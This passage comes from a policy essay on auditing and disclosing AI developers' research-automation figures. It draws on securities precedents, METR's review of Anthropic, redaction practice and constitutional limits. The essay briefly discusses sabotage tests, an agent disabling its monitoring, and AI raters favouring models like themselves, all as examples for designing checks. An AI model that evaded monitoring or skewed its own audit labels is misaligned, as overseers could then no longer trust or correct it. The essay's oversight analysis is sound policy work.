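If a developer forecast that agents would lead 50 per cent of its research by June and they led only 20 per cent, the forecast would be badly wrong but not necessarily unlawful. The developer would be protected if a dated planning document also projected 50 per cent and an unexpected chip shortage followed, but not if a document from the same week as the forecast projected 25 per cent. The same rule has to apply to a developer that forecasts 20 per cent while planning for 50. The 1995 Act imposes no duty to update a forecast, but a regulator that relies on forecasts for early warning should require a revised figure in the next filing.

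If the agents had failed two of 30 sabotage tests, the first half of the mixed sentence would be false, and the forecast based on it would lose its protection, as Quality Systems' profit forecasts did. The second half may not be a forecast, because the developer decides whether agents can start training runs without approval. If its managers have already decided to allow this, the sentence describes a present fact as a future possibility. Developers should therefore have to state on the form whether anyone has approved each planned change to human oversight, and on what date.

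## Verifying the figures

Penalties for reporting false figures deter a developer only if someone is likely to discover the error. Accountants do most of the checking of financial figures, and they spend much of their time examining how a company produces its numbers.

### Who checks a company's accounts

Suppose a factory reports $10 million in sales. The basic evidence is in records such as invoices, delivery notes and bank statements. The factory also has internal controls, which are routines that prevent or catch errors and theft. For example, the clerk who records sales is not allowed to approve refunds, and each month a second person compares recorded sales with the money in the bank. An outside auditor tests these routines and traces a selection of sales back to the delivery notes. PCAOB inspectors then choose some audits and read the auditor's working papers.

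Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the executives who certify each periodic report to tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in internal controls, and about any fraud by staff who play a significant part in those controls. Section 404 requires management to assess the controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the auditor must give its own opinion on them. A newly listed company normally has until its second annual report to comply with section 404, so Anthropic would first have to provide this assessment in early 2028.

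The section 404 assessment will not cover the share of research that Claude leads, because the assessment, like the audit, concerns only financial reporting. Section 302 does apply to the procedures that produce operating figures, but no outsider has to test those procedures. An auditor reads the rest of the annual report only for conflicts with the accounts, and this check would seldom expose a wrong key performance indicator.

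A developer could set up similar controls for automation metrics. For example, it could use the cluster's job log as the record of agents' compute use, and each month compare the hours in that log with the hours the data centre billed. If the log showed 800,000 chip-hours and the bill showed a million, someone would have to account for the other 200,000 before the company filed its report. This check would probably have caught the missing overseas cluster in the earlier example.

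### How Shell overstated its oil reserves

Proved reserves are the oil and gas that a company can be reasonably certain of extracting under current conditions. Engineers estimate them from wells and geological surveys, and investors use them to judge whether an oil company is replacing what it pumps. On 9 January 2004 Royal Dutch/Shell announced that about 3.9 billion barrels, a fifth of the reserves it had reported as proved, did not qualify. The correction eventually grew to 4.47 billion barrels, or 23 per cent. Shell had claimed to replace all the oil and gas it extracted between 1998 and 2002, but it had replaced only about 80 per cent.

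Much of the oil and gas did exist. In 1997, for instance, Shell counted as proved more than 500 million barrels' worth of gas at Gorgon, off Australia, although it had no firm buyers and had not committed to developing the field. Its partners in the field did not count their shares as proved. The dispute was about the meaning of "proved", much as two developers might disagree about whether an AI "led" a task.

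The SEC found that Shell's internal guidelines did not follow the official definition. The company's internal check on its estimates was one retired Shell engineer, who worked part-time without staff and was supposed to cover operations worldwide. In November 2003 the head of exploration told the chairman by email that he was "sick and tired about lying" about the reserves. Shell's outside auditors had not given an opinion on the reserves, because US accounting rules class them as unaudited supplementary information. Shell paid $120 million to settle with the SEC.

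Outside petroleum engineers helped Shell review its fields after the scandal. In a typical reserves audit, such engineers make their own estimates for a large part of the company's fields and judge whether the company's total is reasonable, which by convention means within about 10 per cent of theirs. A reviewer who knew the SEC's definition would have asked to see Gorgon's sales contracts. But these engineers usually work from data that the company supplies, so they are much better at catching optimistic estimates than fabricated data.

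When the SEC rewrote its reserves rules in 2008, it required companies to describe their controls over the estimates and the qualifications of the person in charge, but it did not require outside review. A company that claims a third party has audited its reserves must file the third party's report. An automation statute should include at least this last rule, so that no developer can call a figure "independently verified" without showing what the verifier did.

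### Whether control audits are worth the cost

In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) studied small companies that assess their own controls without an auditor's opinion. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some companies reported that weak controls were effective, and the researchers estimated that these companies lost $719 million in earnings by not fixing the problems. Investors were also slow to learn of the problems, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value. These estimates depend on a model that predicts which companies had weaknesses they did not report, so the balance of costs and savings could change if the model is wrong.

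Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above and just below the size at which the section first applied. Complying led companies to report earnings more cautiously, but on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. Cost is a much weaker objection for AI developers, since a 2009 SEC staff study put the average cost of full compliance at only about $2.3 million a year.

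A better objection is that control audits often miss the problem. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) found that, among companies that later corrected their accounts because of control weaknesses, only a minority had reported any weakness at the time.

Inspecting auditors seems to improve their work. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) compared audit firms and years in which inspectors found different numbers of faults. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's control audits, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions on its clients' controls. It issued more of them to clients whose accounts were wrong, which suggests that the auditors were doing better work and not just protecting themselves. Their fees also rose, presumably because the extra work took time. The study can't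 show whether investors gained more than the companies paid.

Inspections work only if the auditor can't prepare for them. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine, then revised some of its working papers before the inspectors arrived. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case. There are only a handful of AI developers, so an examiner of automation reports can't hide which companies it will visit, but it can hide which weeks, projects and figures it will check.

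### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions every year. The state already had sensible-looking safeguards: an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants could buy a report for less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably never took them.

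The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half continued as before. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the real cost of the work. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

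Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new arrangement cut that share by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where someone other than the plant assigned and paid them. This suggests that the improvement came from incentives rather than better auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants with assigned auditors, and it fell most at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

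The researchers introduced all the changes as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and repeating them would achieve less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work.

Some of this transfers easily to AI. A regulator could collect a fee from each developer, pay examiners from the fund and have a second team repeat part of their work. Repeating the work may be easier than in Gujarat, because a developer's stored logs stay the same while emissions change from day to day. Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas few organisations can assess frontier AI research, and some of them already work with the developers. The auditors and engineers in Gujarat also used the same equipment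 to measure the same chemicals. AI examiners have no equally settled way to measure who led a research project, so a gap between two examiners' results might come from different methods rather than dishonesty.

### What METR could and could not check at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the nearest thing so far to an audit of research automation. When METR reviewed the February 2026 risk report, it judged the conclusion separately from the reasons Anthropic gave for it. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this, because the staff survey was weak and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

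METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote a second review covering the changes, but it published both reviews and recommended the first. Publishing both is a useful practice. Financial auditors usually get a company to correct its accounts before publication, so the public never learns how bad the draft was. The February report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers did not consider whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

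The second exercise was much more thorough. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

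METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If a developer's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, its pace is 1.9 times the old one. The table compares Anthropic's pace since October 2025 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
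| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval makes the main result look more certain than it is, because it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that the benchmarks understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The team's overall judgement was not unanimous and concerned only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

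Access to internal models still made a difference. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that the pace jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise did not change. Newer internal models made that conclusion much harder to defend. They also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a document for an earlier model.

METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration is much shakier. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. An earlier METR survey, from May, gives a reason for caution, because respondents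 reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work (METR, 2026).

A rival explanation appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started by a pseudonymous writer in 2024. OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Coding agents were then too weak to explain this. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later, and each company sped up only once. If Anthropic sped up because it adopted the same training method later, AI assistance may explain much less than 80 per cent.

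METR may have seen evidence that answers this objection, but outsiders can't tell. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing what it could not discuss. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A government would want to check that finding, but the evidence for it was redacted.

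Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. This is a more serious limit than redaction, because the examiner never saw the evidence. When a company restricts a financial audit in this way, the auditor has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one. An automation statute should let the regulator set the scope of each examination, so that a developer cannot cancel part of it. It should also give the regulator the unredacted findings.

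### A sampling check of a reported 26 per cent

Much of METR's work required judgement, but an examiner could check some figures by sampling. Take Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26 per cent of its research work, and suppose for simplicity that every task counts equally. An examiner draws 400 tasks at random from the developer's log, applies the developer's definition and finds that AI led 104 of them, or 26 per cent. The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is

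1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4 points either way. The true share in the log is therefore probably between 22 and 30 per cent. If it were really 35 per cent, a sample of 400 would almost certainly expose the error. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, but halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

The margin of error covers only sampling error. Suppose the developer counts a task as AI-led whenever AI wrote the first draft, even if a researcher then redid half of it. The examiner, using the same definition, would again get about 26 per cent, though a stricter definition might give 15. Checking every task in the log would not fix this, because the examiner would still be using the developer's definition.

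An AI rater causes a similar problem. If Claude labels the tasks and the examiner checks the labels by running Claude again, the two sets will mostly agree, including where both are wrong. Claude might miss an idea that a researcher suggested over lunch, or give too much credit to models like itself. Suppose two outside researchers read the same 400 tasks without seeing Claude's labels, interview some of the staff and count 64 tasks, or 16 per cent, as AI-led. The ten-point gap from Claude's figure cannot come from the choice of tasks, because everyone rated the same ones. The outside researchers may be wrong too, so the examiner should report how often they disagreed with each other and look closely at the tasks where both disagreed with Claude.

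Sampling from the log also can't find work that was never recorded there. Financial auditors deal with this by checking delivery notes against the accounts, as well as the accounts against delivery notes. An examiner could likewise pick jobs from the data centre's billing records and check whether each one appears in the task log.

Random samples can miss rare events. If an agent disabled its monitoring in one task in a thousand, a random sample of 400 tasks would miss this about two times in three. Examiners should search the whole log for signs of serious incidents and use random samples to measure common things, such as how often a person read the code.

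### Who chooses and pays the examiner

Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard of independence under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. By then, Anthropic had begun giving METR more permanent access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

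An assessor can also depend on a developer for reasons other than money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would struggle to meet the independence rules for accountants. During the eleven-week assessment, one team member had been in talks with Anthropic about a job and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

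Gyges's criticism describes the arrangement fairly, but METR did publish conclusions awkward for Anthropic a week after Anthropic's draft prospectus. METR also warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An examiner whose access depends on the developer's goodwill has a reason to be gentle even if it takes no money. A statute could remove most of that reason by having the regulator appoint examiners for fixed terms, paying them from a levy on developers and forbidding developers to dismiss them. It could also limit job moves between examiners and developers. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year.

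Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because the companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. Making examiners independent would not solve this problem. Her objection applies less to compute logs than to judgements about risk or acceleration, so examiners could give a firm opinion on figures that come from logs. For a figure such as METR's 80 per cent, they could publish their own estimate next to the developer's and explain the difference, without certifying either.

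### Employees who report false figures

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. The counts include only frauds that somebody exposed, and auditors may have prevented others. Still, an engineer who knows that a cluster is missing from the log can report an omission that a visiting examiner would struggle to find.

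Most employee whistleblowers whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed about 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Since 2010 the SEC has also paid whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million.

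Similar rewards might work less well at AI developers, where senior researchers may own shares worth far more than any likely award. Legal protection, a confidential channel to the regulator and a ban on contracts that punish disclosure would probably matter more to them. SB 53's protections are too narrow for this purpose, because they could cover an employee who fears a catastrophe but might not cover one who knows only that the reported review rate is 20 points too high. An automation statute should protect anyone who reasonably believes that a filing is false or that the developer has hidden records from an examiner, and let them show the regulator the relevant logs without breaching a confidentiality agreement.

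## Deciding what is public and what is confidential

Whistleblowers and examiners can help a regulator correct a false figure even if the figure stays confidential. Publishing the figures would let academics, journalists and rival engineers check them too. But competitors would also learn from them, and the resulting harm to the company is called a proprietary cost. With AI, publication might also harm the public, because rivals could learn what works and automate their research faster.

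Some figures are much riskier to publish than others. Publishing the share of code changes that staff read gives rivals almost no help in training a better model. IFP would also like developers to publish how they divide compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and other uses, and that information could save a rival months of experiments.

Some figures are sensitive mainly because they are embarrassing. Chan and colleagues treat subversion incidents as sensitive because publicity could undermine confidence in a company's products and reveal specific vulnerabilities. The risk of revealing vulnerabilities justifies withholding the details of an attack until the developer has fixed the weakness. Loss of confidence is a poor reason for secrecy, since customers who lose confidence after learning of real incidents are using the information sensibly.

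### How companies redact their contracts

US public companies have to file their material contracts with the SEC, which publishes them. Before 2019, a company that wanted to black out a price or a technical specification had to apply to the SEC and include an unredacted copy. If the SEC refused, the company had to file the contract again without the redactions, as the Wake Forest Law Review explains.

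In *FAST Act Modernization and Simplification of Regulation S-K* (2019), the SEC stopped requiring companies to apply for confidential treatment before redacting information that was immaterial and would probably cause competitive harm if published. Commissioner Robert Jackson objected that this ended the staff's role as "gatekeepers", according to Pomerantz's *SEC Trims Public Company Disclosure Rules*. The SEC later replaced the competitive-harm condition with an easier one. According to Troutman Pepper's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts*, the information must still be immaterial, but now it only has to be a type that the company customarily and actually keeps private.

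*Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) calls the 2019 conditions inherently contradictory, because a detail that would help a competitor is usually important to investors too. An automation statute can avoid the contradiction by allowing that a figure may be both important and secret. The developer would give the regulator every figure and could redact figures only in the public version.

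### Who redacts, and what it costs them

In *Redacted Disclosure*, Verrecchia and Weber (2006) found that companies in competitive industries were more likely to redact, as one would expect if they were protecting secrets from rivals. Loss-making companies were also more likely to redact, while those issuing long-term debt were less likely to. Redaction made shares harder to trade. When dealers suspect that someone else knows more than they do, they protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices.

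The cost of redaction is easier to see when companies first sell shares to the public. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone 2016) summarises a study of 2,199 offerings between 1996 and 2011, in which about 40 per cent of the companies redacted at least one contract. Their shares rose about seven percentage points more on the first day of trading than those of companies that disclosed everything, so on a $100 million offering a company that redacted gave up roughly $7 million more to the first buyers. The companies that redacted were then more profitable than others in their industry for three years, and their sales grew faster. This suggests that many of them had secrets worth protecting, although companies with better prospects may have been more inclined to redact.

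Other companies seem to redact in order to hide bad news. In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, Bao, Kim and Su took unusually heavy short selling as a sign that a company's managers knew something unfavourable, since short sellers profit when a share price falls. Companies with more short selling asked to redact more often in the next quarter. Redactions tended to come before poor results when short selling was heavy, and before good results when it was light. The researchers also mention, as an anecdote, that Tesla made almost 3,000 redactions covering two quarters of 2017 in which it lost $955 million. But Tesla also had plenty of technology to protect, so its losses don't prove that it was hiding bad news.

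Redaction became 23 per cent more frequent after the 2019 change, according to SMU's *Redacted* (2023), an account of research by Thompson and colleagues. Insiders already traded more after their companies filed redacted contracts than after they filed complete ones, and Thompson and colleagues found that this difference grew after the change. *The Unintended Consequences of Deregulating Confidential Treatments* (Han, 2026) found that redaction became less closely linked to competition and more closely linked to needlessly complicated reporting. The pandemic began less than a year after the change and may explain part of these results, but they are what one would expect if some companies used their new freedom to hide more than trade secrets.

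A better rule for public automation reports would therefore require developers to get the regulator's permission before withholding figures. With only five filers, the regulator could review every request within weeks. Anthropic was free to redact METR's report without such a review. Under an automation statute, a developer would have to explain how a competitor could use each figure it wanted to withhold. Permission could expire after a year unless the developer showed that disclosure would still cause harm.

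### Whether Regulation FD stopped private tips

Under Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD), a company that deliberately gives material information to favoured investors or analysts must make it public at the same time. If an executive discloses such information by accident, the company generally has 24 hours to publish it.

Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson's review of the research, *Regulation FD* (2013), found that the loss of information Leuz and Wysocki described did not extend to the average company. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Enhanced Stock Disclosure Rules Have Raised Costs for Small Firms* reports that 67 per cent of respondents to a 2001 American Bar Association survey thought the rule affected small and mid-sized companies more than large ones. AI developers are high-technology companies but not small ones, so their response to a similar rule is hard to predict.

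Selective disclosure continued under Regulation FD. *Trading Prior to the Disclosure of Material Information* (Campbell, Twedt and Whipple, 2016) found that trading patterns just before companies published news under the rule suggested that some investors already had it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Reg FD's Dilemma* (2024) describes companies that, in private meetings, gave some professional investors better answers than they gave others who asked the same questions. Some of this may be legal, because companies can still share immaterial details that a skilled analyst can combine into valuable information.

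Enforcement seems to affect how well the rule works. In 2005 the SEC lost its first court case under the rule, against the software company Siebel Systems, whose finance chief had made upbeat remarks at private meetings. *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (2025) found that analysts' reports then became more informative, especially after private meetings that the researchers could observe. The effect faded once the SEC resumed enforcement in 2009. Law firm partners told the researchers that the defeat had made managers less worried about liability.

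Regulation FD covers only companies that report to the SEC, so a private developer can show investors automation figures that it keeps from everyone else. An automation statute could require the developer to send the regulator, on the same day, any automation figure it gives to investors or major customers. Officials could then compare what the developer tells people who want fast progress with what it tells people who worry about oversight.

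### Form PF and the trouble with secret reports

The closest securities precedent for confidential automation reports is Form PF, which Congress provided for after the 2008 financial crisis. Advisers to hedge funds and other private funds use it to report their funds' size, borrowing and investments. The SEC shares the information with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that watches for threats to the whole financial system, but publishes only statistics that combine many funds. The largest hedge fund advisers file every quarter, and since December 2023 they have also had to report certain emergencies, such as extraordinary losses, within 72 hours.

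Form PF's confidential reporting is very similar to what Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, and it shows that companies with valuable secrets can file detailed reports without publishing them. But few people defend a form that outsiders never see. Regulators adopted changes to Form PF in February 2024 but have repeatedly postponed the compliance date, which has moved from March 2025 to July 2027, according to Deloitte's *SEC Chairman Announces Further Extension of Compliance Date*. In April 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed to cut the form back, according to the SEC's announcement, *SEC and CFTC Jointly Propose Amendments to Reduce Private Fund Reporting Burdens* (Newsfile, 2026).

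The proposed cuts to Form PF may be sensible. Raising the filing threshold from $150 million in private fund assets to $1 billion would exempt about half of the advisers from filing while still covering more than 90 per cent of the assets, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC and CFTC Propose Amendments to Form PF to Reduce Reporting Burdens* (2026). But outsiders can't judge whether regulators would lose anything important, because they don't know how regulators use the data. By contrast, investors who read quarterly company reports sent the SEC many letters when it proposed to make the reports optional. An automation statute could therefore require the regulator to publish an annual account of which decisions the confidential filings had informed.

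### Four designs for automation reports

The main proposals for automation reports differ in who would see a named developer's figures.

| Design | Public information | Confidential information |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus combined industry data | Each developer's full filing |
| Chan and colleagues' suggestion for governments | Possibly industry-wide aggregates | Each developer's figures for the most informative metrics |
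| IFP | Most information, including company-level automation figures | Some details of cutting-edge breakthroughs |
| METR's 2026 pilot | One report on the industry | A separate report for each company |

IFP presents its design as a return to earlier disclosure practices. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training and data in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how a model's performance depends on its size, data and compute. The disclosures IFP now wants include how often people review each type of task, how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI rather than people, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. These figures would be very useful to outsiders, but companies are unlikely to volunteer all of them because the market is much more competitive than it was in 2020.

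METR has tried sharing information in tiers. Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised it, describes a pilot in which METR assessed the risk of losing control of AI agents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' models and to non-public information, wrote a private report for each company, and then published a report of more than 300 pages on its findings across all four. A regulator could use the same arrangement and also receive the private reports. Readers of the public report would benefit from evidence they couldn't see, but they would have to trust METR's summary of it.

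The blueprint's choice to publish oversight summaries is the best starting point, though its claim that this category is less commercially sensitive is only partly right. Chan and colleagues consider figures on defects in AI-produced work sensitive because they could expose poor oversight. The public would want to know about poor oversight, so the statute should specify which figures each summary must contain. Otherwise a developer could describe its review procedures without reporting how often it follows them.

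### How an average can reveal one developer's figure

Combining data protects individual hedge funds because there are thousands of them. It would protect a handful of developers much less, for example if four developers told the regulator what share of their research compute their agents use and the regulator published only the average.

| Developer | Agents' share of research compute | Has the developer published it? |
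|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | Yes |
| B | 26% | Yes |
| C | 24% | No |
| D | 12% | No |
| Average | 20% | Published by the regulator |

An average of 20 across four developers means that the shares add up to 80. Developer C knows its own share, so it can subtract that and the two public figures:

80 − 18 − 26 − 24 = 12.

C now knows exactly how far behind D is, although D never published anything. D can work out C's figure in the same way.

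Changes in the average over time can reveal one developer's figure even to people outside the industry. If a fifth developer joins in the next quarter and the average rises to 22, the five shares add up to 110. Anyone who assumes the first four still total 80 can estimate the newcomer's share at 30 per cent. If each of the four had actually risen by a point, that estimate would be four points too high, but still close enough to be useful to a competitor.

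Other statistics have similar problems. The median of five figures is always one developer's exact figure, although readers may not know whose. A total can be almost as revealing if one developer is much larger than the rest. US antitrust agencies used to generally accept exchanges of price and cost data between competing health-care providers if each statistic combined at least five providers, no provider contributed more than a quarter of the total, and the data were over three months old. A statistic combining only four AI developers would not meet that standard, which the agencies withdrew in 2023 partly because they thought it too permissive.

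The regulator could publish a range instead. If it reported only that the average was between 15 and 25 per cent, the four shares could add up to anything from 60 to 100, and C could conclude only that D's share was no more than 32 per cent. But the average could rise from 16 to 24 per cent without changing the published range. Publishing exact figures a year late would preserve the trend and make the figures less useful to competitors, but they would come too late to serve as a warning.

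Averages also hide the developer that people should worry about. If four developers review 85 per cent of their AI-written code and the fifth reviews 10 per cent, the average is 70 per cent, which looks reassuring. For oversight, the public needs a separate figure for each named developer.

### Limits on forcing companies to speak publicly

The US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies say things in public. The most lenient test for such requirements comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure. Under *Zauderer*, the government can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what a business offers, as long as the requirement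 is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome.

Courts disagree about how far this test extends beyond advertising. The Dodd-Frank Act made companies investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some companies had to state, in a report to the SEC and on their websites, that products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down that requirement by two votes to one but left the rest of the reporting duty in place. The court held that *Zauderer* did not apply outside advertising and product labels, and that the statement was controversial in any case because it implied that the companies were morally responsible for a war.

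This ruling points to a legal risk in one part of the blueprint, which would test whether each developer's human oversight is "meaningful". A law that made a developer announce that its oversight was not meaningful would closely resemble the conflict minerals label. It would be much safer to make the developer publish that nobody had read 330 of its 1,000 code changes and let readers draw their own conclusion.

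*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the more important precedent for developers in California. A state law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and the state published these reports. The Ninth Circuit held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take positions on controversial questions. California agreed in February 2025 not to enforce them. The share of compute that agents use is far less political, but a question such as "Is your research dangerously automated?" would invite the same objection.

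Litigation over two California climate laws could clarify how much the state can require companies to disclose. SB 253 requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires those above $500 million to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. A federal judge refused to block either law in August 2025. That November, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during the appeal but left SB 253 in force, and it heard argument in January 2026. The court did not explain why it treated the two laws differently, though a company's emissions are closer to plain fact than its opinion of its future risks is.

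California's AB 2013 is closer to automation reporting. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law. He accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown what was unusual about its own datasets. He also saw nothing in the law that required the company to state opinions. This was an early ruling by a trial judge, so it doesn't settle whether such laws are constitutional.

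### Why confidential reports face an easier test

Companies already give the government a great deal of information in tax returns, safety records and bank examinations. When an investment manager objected to reporting its holdings to the SEC, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the compelled-speech claim in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011). It stressed that the Commission was the report's only audience. The main concern in the cases about public statements is that a company is made to deliver the government's message to its customers, which a confidential filing doesn't do.

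Even confidential reporting can raise constitutional problems. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state the names of their major donors in confidence. The state had hardly used the names in investigations and had accidentally put almost 2,000 of the confidential forms online. The case concerned people's freedom to support causes privately, which an AI developer's compute records don't affect. But it suggests that a regulator should collect only what it will use and be able to prove that it keeps the information safe.

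In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit also ruled against a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content and give the state the assessments on request. The court held that this probably violated the First Amendment, even though the assessments would stay confidential, because businesses had to give opinions about the harm that speech might cause. A requirement to report automation metrics from a developer's own logs is somewhat easier to defend than one to report forecasts and judgements about risk. The statute should therefore let the rest of the duty survive if a court strikes out the requirement for forecasts and judgements.

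### The trade-secret objection

Developers can also argue that their figures are property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data about its pesticides. The government could owe Monsanto compensation for disclosing data that the government had promised to keep secret, but not for data that Monsanto submitted after the law said the agency might disclose it. The Court reasoned that Monsanto had accepted this condition in exchange for permission to sell its products. The government would have a weaker argument against a developer that needs no licence to train a model. In 2002 an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette.

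A trade secret remains a secret when only the regulator sees it. Federal employees who leak trade secrets commit a crime, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from release. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use by ruling that a company doesn't have to prove that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. Publishing a review rate or a count of incidents reveals a result but not the method behind it.

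A developer may still reasonably worry about theft. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's own filing system and stole unpublished earnings announcements, which traders used to make more than $4 million. A file showing how five developers automate their research would be worth much more to a foreign intelligence service. The regulator should therefore hold as little as it can and leave the most sensitive records with the developer. The information could be divided like this:

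| Information | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, share of AI-written code that people read, overall detection rate in sabotage tests, number of serious incidents | Everyone, with the developer named | Every quarter |
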